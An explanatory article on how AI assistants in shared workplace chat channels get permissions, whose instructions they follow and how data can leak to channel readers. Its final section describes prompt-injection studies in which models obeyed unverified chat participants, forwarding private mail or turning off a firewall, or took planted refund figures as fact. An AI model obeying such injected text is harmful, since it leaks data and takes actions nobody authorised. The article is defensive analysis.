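# Channel limits and human approval for AI assistants in shared team channels

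## How an AI assistant works inside a team channel

An AI assistant in a team channel is a program, run by a large language model, that takes part in a group conversation at work. It reads people's messages and carries out tasks for them through other software, such as a code repository or a customer database. The example with the most detailed public documentation is an assistant for the chat service Slack from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). Microsoft and OpenAI sell comparable products. When an employee types "@Claude" and a request in a channel, everybody else there can read the answer and add to the request or redirect it. Most of the hard questions about permission and approval come from this sharing, which doesn't happen when one person chats with a bot in a browser tab.

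### Workspaces, channels and guests

A workspace is one organisation's area in a team chat service. It contains channels, which are shared conversations, usually about one project or subject. Each channel has a list of members who can read and post. Slack writes channel names with a hash sign, as in #launch-week. Owners and admins run the workspace, and most employees are "full members" in Slack's terms.

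According to Slack's guide to roles, every full member of the workspace can open a public channel, but the general public cannot. In a company of five thousand people, a public channel still has nearly five thousand possible readers. A private channel is open only to people whom someone has added. A thread is a string of replies under a single message, which keeps a side discussion out of the main conversation. A direct message (DM) is a conversation between two people, or a small group, outside any channel.

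People outside a company can join its channels in two ways. The company can give them guest accounts, which Slack recommends for contractors who have no workspace of their own. A single-channel guest sees one channel, and a multi-channel guest sees the channels the company specifies. Two companies can also share a channel while keeping separate workspaces. Slack calls this Slack Connect, and by default an administrator has to approve each shared channel, according to *Manage Common Admin Requests*, a training page from Salesforce, Slack's parent company. Either way, outsiders can read what an assistant posts to the whole channel.

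### What installing an app permits

Slack treats an assistant as an app, which any member can install by default. Owners and admins can require their approval before any app is installed. The person installing the app clicks "Allow" to accept a set of permissions, which Slack calls scopes, that determine what the app can read and do inside Slack. In discussions of assistants, "scope" also has a broader meaning, which is all the channels, tools, data and operations that an assistant is technically able to use.

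Installing an assistant usually gives it little access. Slack says that by default an app gets only the data in people's messages with it, and that it sees a channel's content once somebody adds it to that channel. To reach anything beyond Slack, the assistant also needs a connector, a link that lets it read from or act in another system. For Claude Tag, an Owner of the company's Claude account pairs that account with the Slack workspace, sets a monthly spending limit and adds the assistant to channels. Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread* explains that the assistant has no access of its own to outside systems at that point. Administrators then attach connectors for all of Slack, for one workspace or for a single channel.

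Even with no connectors, the assistant can read its channel's history and search the workspace. According to Anthropic, that search can find messages in public channels the assistant has never joined, just as any employee's search can. An administrator can restrict it to channels the assistant belongs to. A company that wants to keep the assistant away from #finance should therefore check whether the channel is public and whether that restriction is on, because leaving the assistant off the member list isn't always enough.

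### One request from start to finish

Anthropic's documentation gives an invented example set in #launch-week, a channel with nineteen members. At 9:02, Jordan mentions @Claude to ask how launch preparations are going and request a list of open items.

The mention goes to a session that handles messages at the top level of the channel. A session is a run of work with its own record. Since Jordan's request needs some research, the assistant opens a separate session in a thread under the message. Anthropic's servers build a sandbox for that thread, which is a temporary, isolated computer in the cloud where the assistant can open documents, write and run code, or draw a chart. Nothing runs on Jordan's laptop. Another thread in the same channel would get its own sandbox.

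The assistant then reads fourteen open threads and compares them with the launch plan in the company's Drive folders. It accesses the plan through the channel's connector, using a service account that belongs to the assistant, not to Jordan. As it works, it ticks items off a checklist in the thread. The checklist is a single message that the assistant keeps editing, and Slack doesn't send notifications for edits, so anyone who hasn't opened the thread sees no sign of progress.

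At 9:06 Sam, a colleague, replies in the thread and asks for last week's vendor quotes to go in as well. He doesn't mention @Claude or ask Jordan, but the assistant treats his reply as an instruction because anyone in the channel can steer a session once it is active in a thread. At 9:08 the assistant posts the result in the thread, where all nineteen members can read it. Eight items are closed and three are open, and the oldest open item is a venue contract waiting on the legal department.

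A few minutes later Anthropic's system discards the sandbox, and it will build a new one if somebody replies. The thread stays in Slack. Anthropic also keeps a transcript of the session, and deleting a message in Slack doesn't remove it from the transcript. The assistant isn't told when a reply is deleted, so a person who regrets an instruction has to retract it in a new reply. If someone first mentions the assistant partway through a thread, it gets only a window of the messages and could miss a condition that people agreed on at the top, such as "nothing goes to the vendor until legal has signed". Anthropic advises restating anything critical.

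Jordan's request changed nothing outside the channel, but the request in a second invented example, on Anthropic's product overview, leads the assistant to act outside it. In #platform-eng, Dana remarks that the checkout page has felt slow all morning, and Leo asks @Claude to compare response times against that morning's software release and find the cause. The assistant fetches the timings from Datadog, a monitoring service, examines the code that changed and reproduces the slow database query. Then it starts opening a pull request, which is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect. Leo had asked only for the cause, so the fix was the assistant's own addition. It was helpful in this case, and people can still reject a pull request. Many other actions, such as emailing a customer, take effect without review unless someone adds an approval step.

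### What separates it from a private chatbot

As Sam's interruption shows, the most obvious difference is that several people direct the same assistant. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, quotes Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, calling the company's earlier tools "very single player" and the new one "multiplayer". Working in the open lets colleagues see what the assistant is doing, so one of them may notice a wrong assumption before it does damage. It also means that the person who started a task may not be the one who shapes the final result. A one-to-one DM with Claude is closer to using an ordinary chatbot. Claude uses that person's own connectors and generally works in their name.

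A shared assistant also keeps notes. Claude Tag has one set for each channel, which anyone in the channel can inspect and correct, and another for the workspace. Anthropic promised in its launch post that memories would stay within the channels administrators define, so that an assistant set up for sales would pass nothing on to one set up for engineering. The documentation describes a looser separation, in which the assistant can save workspace notes, such as company-wide conventions, from a public channel and read them in every channel. In private channels, it can't add to the workspace notes. A company relying on the separation Anthropic promised should probably keep its sensitive projects in private channels.

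Members can also set up routines, which are tasks that run without anyone waiting for them, either on a schedule or when something happens in a channel or code repository. A routine has the same access as a typed request. A Friday digest of open tickets carries little risk, but a routine that can write to a customer database may do so at night, when nobody is in the channel to press the Stop button.

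The assistant's least familiar behavior is that it may speak without being asked. According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, this happens in DMs, in threads the assistant has already joined, and in a channel when the model rates a message as worth a reply. Until August 2026, a small classifier made the channel decision by looking at each new message on its own. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes its replacement, in which the model weighs the wider conversation, its notes and any standing instructions. It can then answer briefly, start longer work in a thread, add the message to work already under way, or stay silent. In Anthropic's example, one engineer has a theory about a bug, another has posted the evidence, and the assistant opens an investigation even though neither asks for help.

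Anthropic says the new method is roughly 30% better at choosing when to respond. The announcement mentions a grading rubric but gives no error rates, so customers can't tell from the figure how often the assistant will respond when it shouldn't. Any member can turn off automatic responses for a channel. While they are on, the assistant can start work that nobody requested, so there is no requester whose authority can be checked.

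### How shared assistants arrived

Claude Tag is a convenient marker for the change, though it wasn't the first product of its kind. Microsoft (2025) put Channel Agent on its public roadmap in September 2025, as an assistant for Microsoft Teams that could answer questions, write status reports, schedule meetings and send emails. Claude Tag's predecessor, Anthropic's Claude Code in Slack, followed in December. PYMNTS's *Work Management Platform Slack Adds Claude Code* reported that when someone mentioned @Claude, it checked whether the message looked like a coding request and then chose a code repository to work in. Dataconomy's *Anthropic launches Claude Code in Slack* (2025) raised the concern that companies now had another route into sensitive repositories to manage and audit.

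OpenAI came next, two months before Claude Tag. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (22 April 2026) presented assistants that a team builds for a particular workflow, with memory, schedules and optional approval steps. The team can use an assistant in ChatGPT or add it to a Slack channel, though a Slack admin may have to give permission first, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business*. OpenAI built one for itself that answers employees' questions in Slack and can file a ticket when it finds a new problem. OpenAI's customers describe the job first and then choose where the assistant works, whereas Claude Tag is a generalist whose access depends on the channel. OpenAI's order seems more natural for keeping access narrow, but an administrator can get close to it with Claude Tag by giving a channel a single purpose.

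Anthropic launched Claude Tag in beta on 23 June 2026 for companies on its Team and Enterprise plans, replacing the existing Claude in Slack app. The company said that its internal version created 65% of its product team's code. Nolan, reporting the same day and citing Wu, wrote that the assistant was "approving and incorporating" 65% of the team's code changes. Approving code is a very different power from writing it, and Anthropic's wording supports only the claim about writing. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked either claim.

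On 20 August Slack (2026) introduced code channels, temporary channels that an assistant can open for a single project and close when the work is done. *Slack Code* (Steigman and Bowman, 2026) announced support from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub and Vercel from the first day, with OpenAI to follow. Slack has also made it much easier to bring in assistants built elsewhere. Slack's *Build and deploy AI agents in the flow of work* describes one-click deployment from ten outside building tools, aimed at people who don't write code. It claims that every assistant deployed this way inherits the workspace's permissions and data boundaries, though this is the vendor's description of its own product. If the deployment works as advertised, an HR manager or a marketer could add the next assistant to a channel.

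Microsoft has been more restrictive. Its *How Channel Agent works* still labels the product a public preview, allows one agent per channel, and excludes private channels and any channel with guests or external users. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026) reports a January test in which the agent did decline to answer once outsiders were present. The reviewer called this a deal breaker because the companies most likely to pay for the necessary licences usually have guests. The restriction is at least a cautious default. Microsoft is less cautious about new channels, which can get a Channel Agent automatically unless an IT administrator turns that setting off.

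Google's product is a looser match. *Google Chat becomes an agent interface for Workspace* (2026), a Computerworld report reposted on longform.social, quotes the head of Google Cloud on making Chat the place where people talk with "all their agents", and says that Ask Gemini in Chat can work with outside tools such as Jira and Salesforce. But as Google describes it, a person opens Ask Gemini and types into their own conversation, so it is a private assistant inside a chat product rather than a member of a shared channel.

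An organisation that adds a shared assistant has three questions to answer before anyone starts using it:

- Which channels may it join?
- Which tools and data does its job require?
- Which actions must wait for a named person's approval, from the first day of use?

In #launch-week, somebody has to make ordinary decisions about whether the assistant stays when the venue's staff join as guests, whether it needs access to all of the company's Drive or only the launch folder, and whether it may write to the venue about the overdue contract without asking anyone first.

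## Whose permissions a shared assistant uses

Drive, GitHub and customer databases all require an account before they return anything private, so whoever builds a shared assistant has to decide whose account it will use. When Jordan asked for the open launch items in #launch-week, the assistant opened the launch plan with its own service account, and nobody checked whether Jordan could have opened that plan directly. Another product might have used Jordan's login, in which case the same request from Sam could have produced a different answer.

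### Three designs

P(u) is the set of documents that user u may read, and A(c) is the set that administrators have granted the assistant in channel c. The notation also works for actions, with "may delete" or "may deploy" in place of "may read".

Acting as the asker means that the assistant uses the permissions of the person who made the request, P(asker), so its reach changes with each new asker. Leena AI sells an HR assistant for Slack that works this way. According to its *Group Chat Agent for Slack*, anyone in a channel can mention the assistant, and its answers from the company's knowledge base follow the asking employee's permissions. Older Slack apps work similarly. *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), from the security software company Tenable, gives the example of Slack's GitHub app, which uses each person's own GitHub login and can access only what that person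 can. The arrangement is also familiar from private chat. With OpenAI's *ChatGPT Slack app*, each employee connects their own Slack account, and ChatGPT can then search the conversations that employee has access to.

Agent identity means that the assistant uses its own service accounts, so it can reach A(c) no matter who asks. Claude Tag works this way in channels. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), every channel inherits its workspace's connectors unless an administrator overrides them. For example, the assistant might have read-only access to the data warehouse in a general channel and write access in the data team's private channel. Each private channel has its own identity, while the public channels in a workspace share one.

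When a task needs an outside system, the request leaves the sandbox through a network checkpoint that Anthropic calls Agent Proxy (GitHub traffic has a separate one). Agent Proxy checks the request against the administrators' rules and attaches the matching credential. The asker's own account is not used. Anthropic openly accepts that someone who can't open a code repository can therefore still ask Claude to read it, if the channel has access.

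A combined check allows a request only if the channel's grant and the asker's own permissions both cover it. The assistant can reach only the overlap of the two sets, A(c) ∩ P(asker). Anthropic announced a check of this kind for Claude Tag in June 2026, but no product appears to offer one channel by channel yet. The closest available product may be Microsoft's SharePoint agents, which employees can add to Teams chats and channels. Whoever builds an agent picks the sites and files it draws on, and Microsoft's *Share an agent from SharePoint in Teams* explains that it answers with the permissions of the person asking. The agent can therefore use a file only if the builder included it and the asker has access to it. But the builder's selection applies in every chat where the agent is used, so it isn't a grant to a particular channel. The designs overlap somewhat anyway, since any assistant can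 reach only what somebody has connected.

### Three people and three documents

Suppose a private channel has three members: Farah, the finance chief; Ben, who manages the engineers; and Chloe, a marketer. All three may read the launch plan. Farah and Ben may read the budget, and only Farah may read the pay sheet. To let the assistant estimate overtime, an administrator has attached the plan and the pay sheet to the channel without thinking much about who else is in it.

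- P(Farah) = {plan, budget, pay sheet}
- P(Ben) = {plan, budget}
- P(Chloe) = {plan}
- A(c) = {plan, pay sheet}

The assistant's reach then depends on the design and, in two of the three columns, on who asks:

| Who asks | Acting as the asker | Agent identity | Combined check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | plan, budget, pay sheet | plan, pay sheet | plan, pay sheet |
| Ben | plan, budget | plan, pay sheet | plan |
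| Chloe | plan | plan, pay sheet | plan |

All three people can read whatever the assistant posts, so an answer is safe to post only if every reader of the channel may see the material in it. S(c) is the set of documents that every reader may see, P(Farah) ∩ P(Ben) ∩ P(Chloe), which here contains only the plan. Any other document in the table is a possible leak. So acting as the asker can leak when Farah or Ben asks, agent identity can leak whoever asks, and the combined check can leak only when Farah asks.

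The notation is strict because it treats an answer as revealing every document used to produce it. An overtime total reveals less than a list of salaries, although in a team of two or three people the total may be enough to work out the salaries.

OAuth, the standard software commonly uses to get access to a person's accounts, assumes one human who lends out some of their permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, gives an example in which a finance chief has an assistant answer questions in a chat channel. She is allowed to see salary data, but the other members are not. Because the assistant works under her permissions, it could post confidential salaries for all of them to read. This could happen without a break-in, since she is entitled to make every lookup. The system checks only her permissions, even though everyone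 in the channel sees the answer.

This makes using the asker's permissions riskier when the asker is more senior. In the example, Chloe's requests are harmless and Farah's are the worst.

The combined check is the strictest of the three designs and never leaks more than either of the others, but it is safe for every asker only if the channel's grant contains no document that some members may read and others may not. Suppose the pay sheet is in the grant and Farah, who may read it, asks about overtime. The request passes both tests, so the assistant posts the figures in the channel, where Ben and Chloe can read them. Neither test checks whether Ben and Chloe may read the sheet. If the administrator had left the pay sheet out of the grant, the combined check would have blocked the request, but so would agent identity on its own.

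The combined check does prevent Ben or Chloe from getting the pay sheet by asking for it. That kind of leak is an example of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad access uses it on behalf of someone who has less. *7 Claude Tag Security Risks* (Borah, 2026) gives the example of a product manager who triggers a deployment rollback (a return to the previous version of the software) that they could not have run themselves. Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for AI systems, but the example follows from how agent identity works. The combined check is more useful for an action like a rollback than for an answer, because other people in the channel may lack permission to read the answer, which is not a concern with a rollback.

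### Checking the readers

Stopping Farah's leak requires checking the permissions of everyone who will read the answer. South reports that no standard method exists for limiting an assistant to the permissions that a channel's members have in common. According to the paper, finer-grained access rules can do this, but every implementation gets complicated. Matching each person in Slack to the right account in Drive, the HR system and the customer database, each with its own rules about who may see what, is probably harder than running the lookups, since nineteen readers and three documents require only fifty-seven. The readers also change. As Tenable points out, a new member can scroll back through earlier messages, so an answer that was safe when the assistant posted it can reach the wrong person a month later.

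If the person asking a SharePoint agent may see the answer but some members of the chat may not, Microsoft holds the answer back. The asker previews it and decides whether to post it, while the others see a notice that someone is reviewing the response. Channel Agent follows a similar rule. According to Microsoft, the agent won't use a file the asker can't open, and it asks before sharing an answer when other members lack access to the file. Farah would get a warning before the salaries appeared, and although she could still share them, at least that would be her decision.

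When an answer depends on the employee's own data, such as a payslip or leave balance, Leena AI's assistant posts a short notice in the channel and sends the answer by DM. The asker is then the only reader, so S(c) is the same set as P(asker) and the assistant can safely act as the asker. However, Leena AI says the assistant decides where to reply by judging whether an answer is personal or suitable for everyone, and doesn't mention checking the other members' permissions. The assistant could plausibly treat Ben's budget figures as a general answer and post them where Chloe can see them.

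### Why Anthropic chose agent identity

Agent identity does worst in the table, but Anthropic gives two reasons for it. The first is that the assistant increasingly works while the person who made the request is away. By Anthropic's estimate, the length of tasks an AI system can reliably finish alone has doubled about every four months. Claude Tag can also schedule its own tasks and work on a project over hours or days, so it may need to open a document long after that person has logged off.

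In an independent example from South, an assistant onboards a new employee. Over days or weeks it orders equipment, creates a record in the HR system and enrols the person in benefits programmes. Access that expires with the requesting manager's session doesn't suit this work, so the paper concludes that the assistant needs a lasting identity of its own. It also warns that this identity is a valuable target, because an intruder who takes it over can keep acting across all those systems. The company would then need to cut it off everywhere at once. Anthropic counts being able to do this as a strength of agent identity, since revoking one identity ends the access wherever the assistant used it, without going through dozens of employees' accounts.

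The choice of design matters most for scheduled work. In Claude Tag, routines and anything else the assistant starts on its own in a channel use the channel's access, never a person's connectors. If Jordan sets up a Friday report and then moves to another team, the report should keep working with the same access, as long as the channel keeps its connectors. The drawback is that no individual's permissions limit what a routine can access, and that access doesn't shrink when someone leaves.

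A combined check would have to handle routines, which run without an asker. It could check the creator's current permissions on every run, but then the team's report would stop when the creator leaves. It could use the permissions the creator had at the start, but those become outdated. Or it could skip the personal check for routines, which would let people use a routine to avoid that check. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify which of these Anthropic intends.

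Anthropic's other reason is that several people steer the same task. If three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, no one person's permissions are always the right ones. The same problem arose in #launch-week, when Sam added vendor quotes to Jordan's request. If the assistant had been acting as Jordan, Sam would have been using Jordan's access. If it had switched to Sam's permissions, it might have lost access to the launch plan halfway through the task.

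This second reason is weaker than it looked in June, because Anthropic has since found a way around it. Sébastien's *Claude Tag* (2026), a set of independent notes on the product, dates the change to 24 September. Until then, Anthropic allowed only service-account connections in shared channels. Now the assistant can also use a member's personal connectors for a task that member requested, if the member agrees. Other people's requests in the thread still run on the channel's access, and Anthropic designed the assistant to treat their messages as information about the task, not as instructions. This settles whose permissions apply, but it means only one person can steer that part of the work.

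In one case in Sébastien's notes, Priya asks the assistant to compare her plan in Google Drive with what her team has released. The assistant reads the code changes through the channel's GitHub connector and the plan through Priya's own Drive connector, then posts the comparison. For this task it can reach A(c) ∪ P(asker), which is everything the channel grants plus everything Priya can access, or at least the part of her access that she has connected. This is close to the opposite of a combined check, because her permissions add to the channel's grant instead of limiting it.

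Anthropic argued in June that a shared channel couldn't expose anyone's private documents because the assistant there didn't use anyone's personal login. As Sébastien observes, the assistant can now use personal credentials, though only for the requester's own task and after a prompt. The finance chief's leak is therefore possible in Claude Tag even when the channel has no access to the pay sheet. Farah can ask to review each result before it posts. If she doesn't, an automatic screen checks for sensitive content such as compensation records, but it doesn't check whether the other members have the same access she does.

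### When an invitation brings access

Under agent identity, whoever controls the member list has a say in who can use the assistant's access. Dern (2026), in *Claude Tag*, describes a private channel for launching a new billing feature, where an administrator has connected Claude to the analytics warehouse and two code repositories, one containing the checkout service. A marketer who has never had access to the warehouse or the code joins the channel for the launch, asks Claude how many enterprise accounts signed up last week, and gets the number. She could just as easily ask for the checkout code, including any API keys (passwords for programs) left in it. She files no access request and nobody approves one, so Dern concludes that a Slack invite now grants access.

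Dern works in product marketing at Oasis Security, which sells software for managing accounts like Claude's and so benefits when people are alarmed about them. Tenable, which discussed the design with Anthropic's security team before publishing, seems to reject the claim outright, saying that channel invitations "do not confer new permissions on the invitee".

Both companies are partly right. P(marketer) hasn't changed, and the marketer still can't open the warehouse herself, but she can now find out anything in P(marketer) ∪ A(c). If the concern is who learns what, Dern has the stronger argument, and Tenable comes close to conceding this in its own advice. It tells customers to treat channel membership as an access boundary and to require approval for invitations to channels with sensitive connectors. It also quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that a public channel's "join policy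 becomes the effective access control" for whatever administrators attach to it.

Anthropic replies that administrators can set a channel's access to suit its least-privileged member, which keeps A(c) inside S(c). In Farah's channel, this means removing the pay sheet and leaving only the plan. Agent identity is then safe there no matter who asks. This also solves the invitation problem, because the assistant can't tell a member anything that member couldn't have looked up. Acting as the asker would still leak the budget, since the channel's grant has no effect on that design.

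This is a good reply, but it creates more work for administrators than it seems to. A channel may have no single least-privileged member. If Ben may read the budget but not the press plan, and Chloe may read the press plan but not the budget, S(c) excludes both documents and is smaller than either person's own set. Somebody has to compare the grant with every member's permissions, and do it again whenever anyone joins. A new member can shrink S(c), leaving the existing grant too wide, particularly if that member is a guest. In a public channel, the comparison has to include every employee who could join.

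Following the rule also makes the assistant less useful. Dern's launch team would lose its signup figures as soon as the marketer arrived, unless it got her access to them. Anthropic reports that the teams who benefit most give Claude generous access from the start and cut it back later, but it also recommends starting with a few channels and adding access one grant at a time. An administrator can't easily do both, and only the second approach fits the least-privileged rule.

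An administrator can undo the whole design by connecting a personal login. Anthropic tells administrators to connect a dedicated account for Claude and never their own, because every member of the channel can use whatever the connected account can reach. According to Tenable, connectors such as Google Drive reuse the credential of the administrator or owner who connected them. If Farah set up the Drive connector with her own login, A(c) would include everything she can open in Drive. Chloe could then ask for the pay sheet at any time without Farah's involvement.

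### Whether the user-level check has shipped

Anthropic's June post described the combined check as an "identity-aware overlay" for organisations with complex clearance structures. The post also promised a way for a user to approve one sensitive action without permanently widening the assistant's access. In August, Borah listed both features as unreleased and advised customers to set up Claude Tag as if the overlay didn't exist.

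It still appears not to have shipped. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) contain no entry for either feature up to 12 November, but this is weak evidence because they also omit personal connectors in channels, which did ship. An entry for 5 November mentions "additional access controls" for Enterprise customers without specifying them. The product documentation at the start of December is stronger evidence. It still lists "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked" as an advantage of the channel's access, which would be false with a combined check switched on. A limited trial with selected customers remains possible, but a company choosing its settings now shouldn't count on the feature.

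Enterprise customers do have a coarser control over individual users: they can restrict who may invoke the assistant. In Farah's channel, an administrator could use it to stop Ben and Chloe from asking the assistant anything. But anyone who is allowed to ask still gets everything in A(c), and the people who aren't can still read the answers.

Tenable expects the overlay to be optional, and says that organisations will also be able to rely on user identity alone in a given channel. An administrator could then pick whichever of the three designs suited the channel's work. As Anthropic has described it, though, the overlay compares the request only with the channel's profile and the requester's permissions. It does not check the other readers, so it would not prevent Farah's leak.

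### Whose name appears in the logs

Each design also produces different records. When an assistant acts as the asker, the connected system usually logs the asker's name. South distinguishes two versions of this. Under impersonation, the assistant uses the person's credentials in a way that makes the two indistinguishable. If the HR system's log shows Farah opening the pay sheet at 9:04, an investigator can't tell whether she or the assistant opened it. In an "on-behalf-of" arrangement, the digital pass the assistant presents identifies both the person who authorized it and the software using it. South argues that the industry should replace impersonation with this kind of delegation.

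By default, agent identity keeps the assistant's actions separate from people's. A pull request from Claude Tag lists the Claude GitHub App as its author and links to the Slack thread it came from, while other services record the service account that the administrator set up. Those records don't include the requester's name. Anthropic provides an audit view that lists every scheduled and one-time task, along with the network calls made under the assistant's identity, and Borah notes that Anthropic's log ties each task to a requester. To learn why the assistant ran a particular query on the data warehouse, someone has to match the warehouse's log with Anthropic's. Sébastien's notes also record a complaint from the Hacker News forum that all actions on GitHub go through a single app identity, so GitHub's log doesn't show which channel's assistant acted. The Slack links help with this, but only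 for pull requests.

With personal connectors, a single task can be logged under different identities. When the assistant compares Priya's plan with the released code, GitHub records the app and Drive records Priya. The detailed work on her part of the task is in a session that only she can open. A combined check could log either the assistant's name or the user's, depending on whose credential makes the call. Anthropic's planned version adds the check to the assistant's own access, so the log would presumably still show the service account.

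Even complete logs may not show who authorised an action. In Borah's rollback example, the deployment system's log records the assistant's account, and Anthropic's log records the product manager who asked. Both entries are accurate, but neither shows that anyone entitled to order a rollback agreed to it. If the assistant had been acting as the product manager, the deployment system would have refused the request, so a successful rollback would be at least some evidence that the asker had the right to run it. A combined check would preserve that evidence. Under agent identity, success proves only that an administrator once gave the channel the ability to run rollbacks. If a routine performs the rollback overnight, the closest thing to an authoriser may be whoever attached the connector, perhaps months earlier and for a different purpose.

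## Who can give the assistant instructions

The product manager in Borah's example could trigger a rollback because the assistant took an order from someone with no authority over the deployment system. Permissions determine what the assistant can reach, but they don't determine whose instructions it follows. This difference is easy to overlook in a channel, where all messages arrive in the same stream.

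Suppose a company has a channel called #support-intake. Nina runs the support team, and Omar is an intern whom the company doesn't want directing the assistant. A web form's app posts each customer complaint to the channel as soon as the customer submits it. Nina, Omar and the app can all post, but only Nina is entitled to instruct the assistant. The assistant also reads the words of customers, who have no accounts, so an administrator who checks the channel's member list won't see them. Their text reaches the assistant under the name of an app that the company installed.

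### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when the assistant wrongly treats text in material it reads as an instruction. A language model takes in everything as one long sequence of text, so a request from Nina and a sentence in a complaint can look much alike. Providers label the parts of the sequence and train their models to respect the labels, but the model still has to do so correctly every time. Anthropic, for instance, tells developers that Claude treats tool results as untrusted data, and that developers should put their own instructions in the user's turn, the part of the input meant for whoever is giving the task.

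*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, defines an injection as outside text meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. The definition rests on authority because wording is a poor test. An installation guide is full of instructions that the assistant should follow, and a harmful message may contain none. In the paper's example, an employee asks an assistant to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund from the order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer claims in the evidence that $1,074.99 is due. That claim is an injection even if it is phrased as a statement of fact. If the employee had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false story about damage would be a lie but not an injection, since buyers are the right source for their own reasons.

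By this definition, a customer writing to #support-intake may tell the assistant what went wrong but not what the refund policy is. Any channel that takes in forms, alerts or customer messages mixes text from people who have authority over the company's decisions with text from people who don't. Even machine-written alerts often quote something an outsider typed, such as a username or the subject of a ticket.

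### Where products draw the line

Slack leaves it to the assistant's provider to decide whose instructions the assistant follows. In its paper on code channels, Slack explains that it adds no permission layer between a developer and an agent. Anyone in the channel can post, the agent receives the messages as any other app would, and the provider's rules determine whether it acts on them. Slack controls which apps an administrator has approved and who belongs to the channel. This division is sensible because Slack can't know which engineers may release code. But a company that has only tightened its Slack settings has decided who may post without deciding whose instructions the assistant will follow.

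According to Anthropic's documentation as of 14 November 2026, anyone in a connected workspace can by default instruct Claude Tag in its channels, with or without a Claude account. An Owner can use a single switch to limit the assistant to people with an account in the company's Claude organisation (Team plan) or people whose role grants access (Enterprise plan).

The Enterprise version is easy to misconfigure. Every built-in role, including User, grants access automatically, and someone in several groups has access if any of them grants it. If Omar has a Claude account, to deny him access the administrator has to give him a custom role without the permission and make sure that none of his other groups grants it.

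Once Omar is excluded, he gets a notice that only he can see if he mentions @Claude. If he replies in a thread that Nina started, Anthropic passes his reply to the model marked as coming from someone who can't use the assistant. Claude can read the reply as context but doesn't take instructions from it. Omar can still influence the result. For example, if he writes that a customer has already agreed to cancel, the assistant may believe him even if he is wrong.

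The switch applies to the whole workspace, and Anthropic offers no way to list the people who may instruct the assistant in a single channel. An administrator who uses the switch to stop Ben and Chloe from questioning the assistant in Farah's channel also blocks them from using it everywhere else, including in DMs. To let somebody instruct the assistant in #launch-week but not in #support-intake, the company has to keep that person out of #support-intake.

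Guru, which sells an assistant that answers questions from a company's stored knowledge, lets an administrator choose for each channel whether the assistant responds to people, bots or both (*Tune how your Slack agent joins the conversation channel by channel*). The people-only setting would suit #support-intake, because the form's posts could no longer start work by themselves.

None of this settles what the assistant should do when two people who may both instruct it disagree. In Claude Tag, a new hire can redirect a task that a director started, just as Sam added to Jordan's request. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) treats each person as a separate principal (someone whose wishes the assistant should serve) with a level of authority. In one of its test scenarios, a junior person's wishes count only where they don't conflict with a senior person's. This works if somebody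 has written the ranking down, which few teams do for a chat channel. Without a written ranking, assistants may follow the person with less authority, settle similar conflicts inconsistently, or accept a superficial sign of identity as proof that their owner is speaking, according to *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that deal with several people.

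An instruction can also outlast the task, because any member who can use Claude Tag can save a rule for everyone's threads in the channel's notes. The review mentions cases in which people who did not own an assistant used its memory to redirect its later work. It is worth checking the notes for such rules before giving the assistant a new connector.

### Replies nobody asked for

Claude Tag replies unprompted by default, which makes it harder to distinguish a post from an instruction. If Nina remarks that someone ought to close the old tickets, the assistant could take this as an instruction. She is entitled to give it, but she may only be thinking aloud.

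Anthropic limits whose messages can trigger an automatic reply, and messages from excluded members never trigger one. If an administrator has allowed Claude to work alongside guests or people from another company, messages from them count only as context unless they mention Claude or appear in a thread it has already joined.

Turning these replies off is probably more reliable than telling Claude to respond only to mentions, because Claude has to remember and apply that rule. A saved rule also doesn't affect threads Claude has already joined. Anthropic explained in July that Claude keeps receiving replies from those threads until someone quiets each one.

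Replies under the plain name "Claude" come from its general presence in the channel, including unprompted ones, while a name with a task description in brackets marks a working session. An investigation that Claude began unprompted would presumably have a description too, so a description doesn't prove that anybody asked for the work.

Dust, another assistant that works in Slack, avoids the problem by answering either every message in a channel or only those that mention it. According to Dust's documentation, no mode reads every message and replies selectively. A mention-only rule is the better starting point for a channel like #support-intake, because it leaves a visible message in which somebody addressed the assistant.

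### How often models follow injected text

Of the 2026 studies, *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) is the closest to workplace chat. It ran OpenClaw, an assistant that works through a user's own accounts and tools, on a real server with test accounts for email, Slack, WhatsApp and Telegram. In each of the three chat services, an unverified participant made five harmful requests, such as forwarding a summary of private mail or turning off the firewall. All five models tested, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, carried out all five requests in all three services. When the researchers put the same five goals in emails, the attacks succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model.

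The researchers traced the difference to how OpenClaw passes messages to the model. Group messages arrived in the user's role, while emails arrived as tool output, so the model had little basis for distinguishing a stranger in the group from its user. Claude Opus 4.6 followed only one of the fifty injected emails but failed every chat test, so its resistance to injected emails didn't protect it in chat. Fifteen cases in one product are a small sample, and the result isn't an estimate for Claude Tag, which has its own rules about whose messages count. It does give buyers reason to ask any vendor in what role other people's messages and bots' posts reach the model.

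Zhao and colleagues then added a filter on incoming text and a check on every tool call, which sent some calls to a person for review. With both in place, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, and the check interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in a set of ordinary tasks. But the researchers had written the rules with these attacks in mind, so the zero success rate is a best case.

Subtler planted text succeeds less often but is harder to stop. Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases, and in 28 of them the assistant works inside a company that shares workspaces with vendors, partners and clients. The others involve code repositories and marketplace disputes. In every case the planted text is meant to corrupt a decision that the task already requires, such as the choice of an amount or a recipient. Without any defence, it succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five models, ranging from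 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1.

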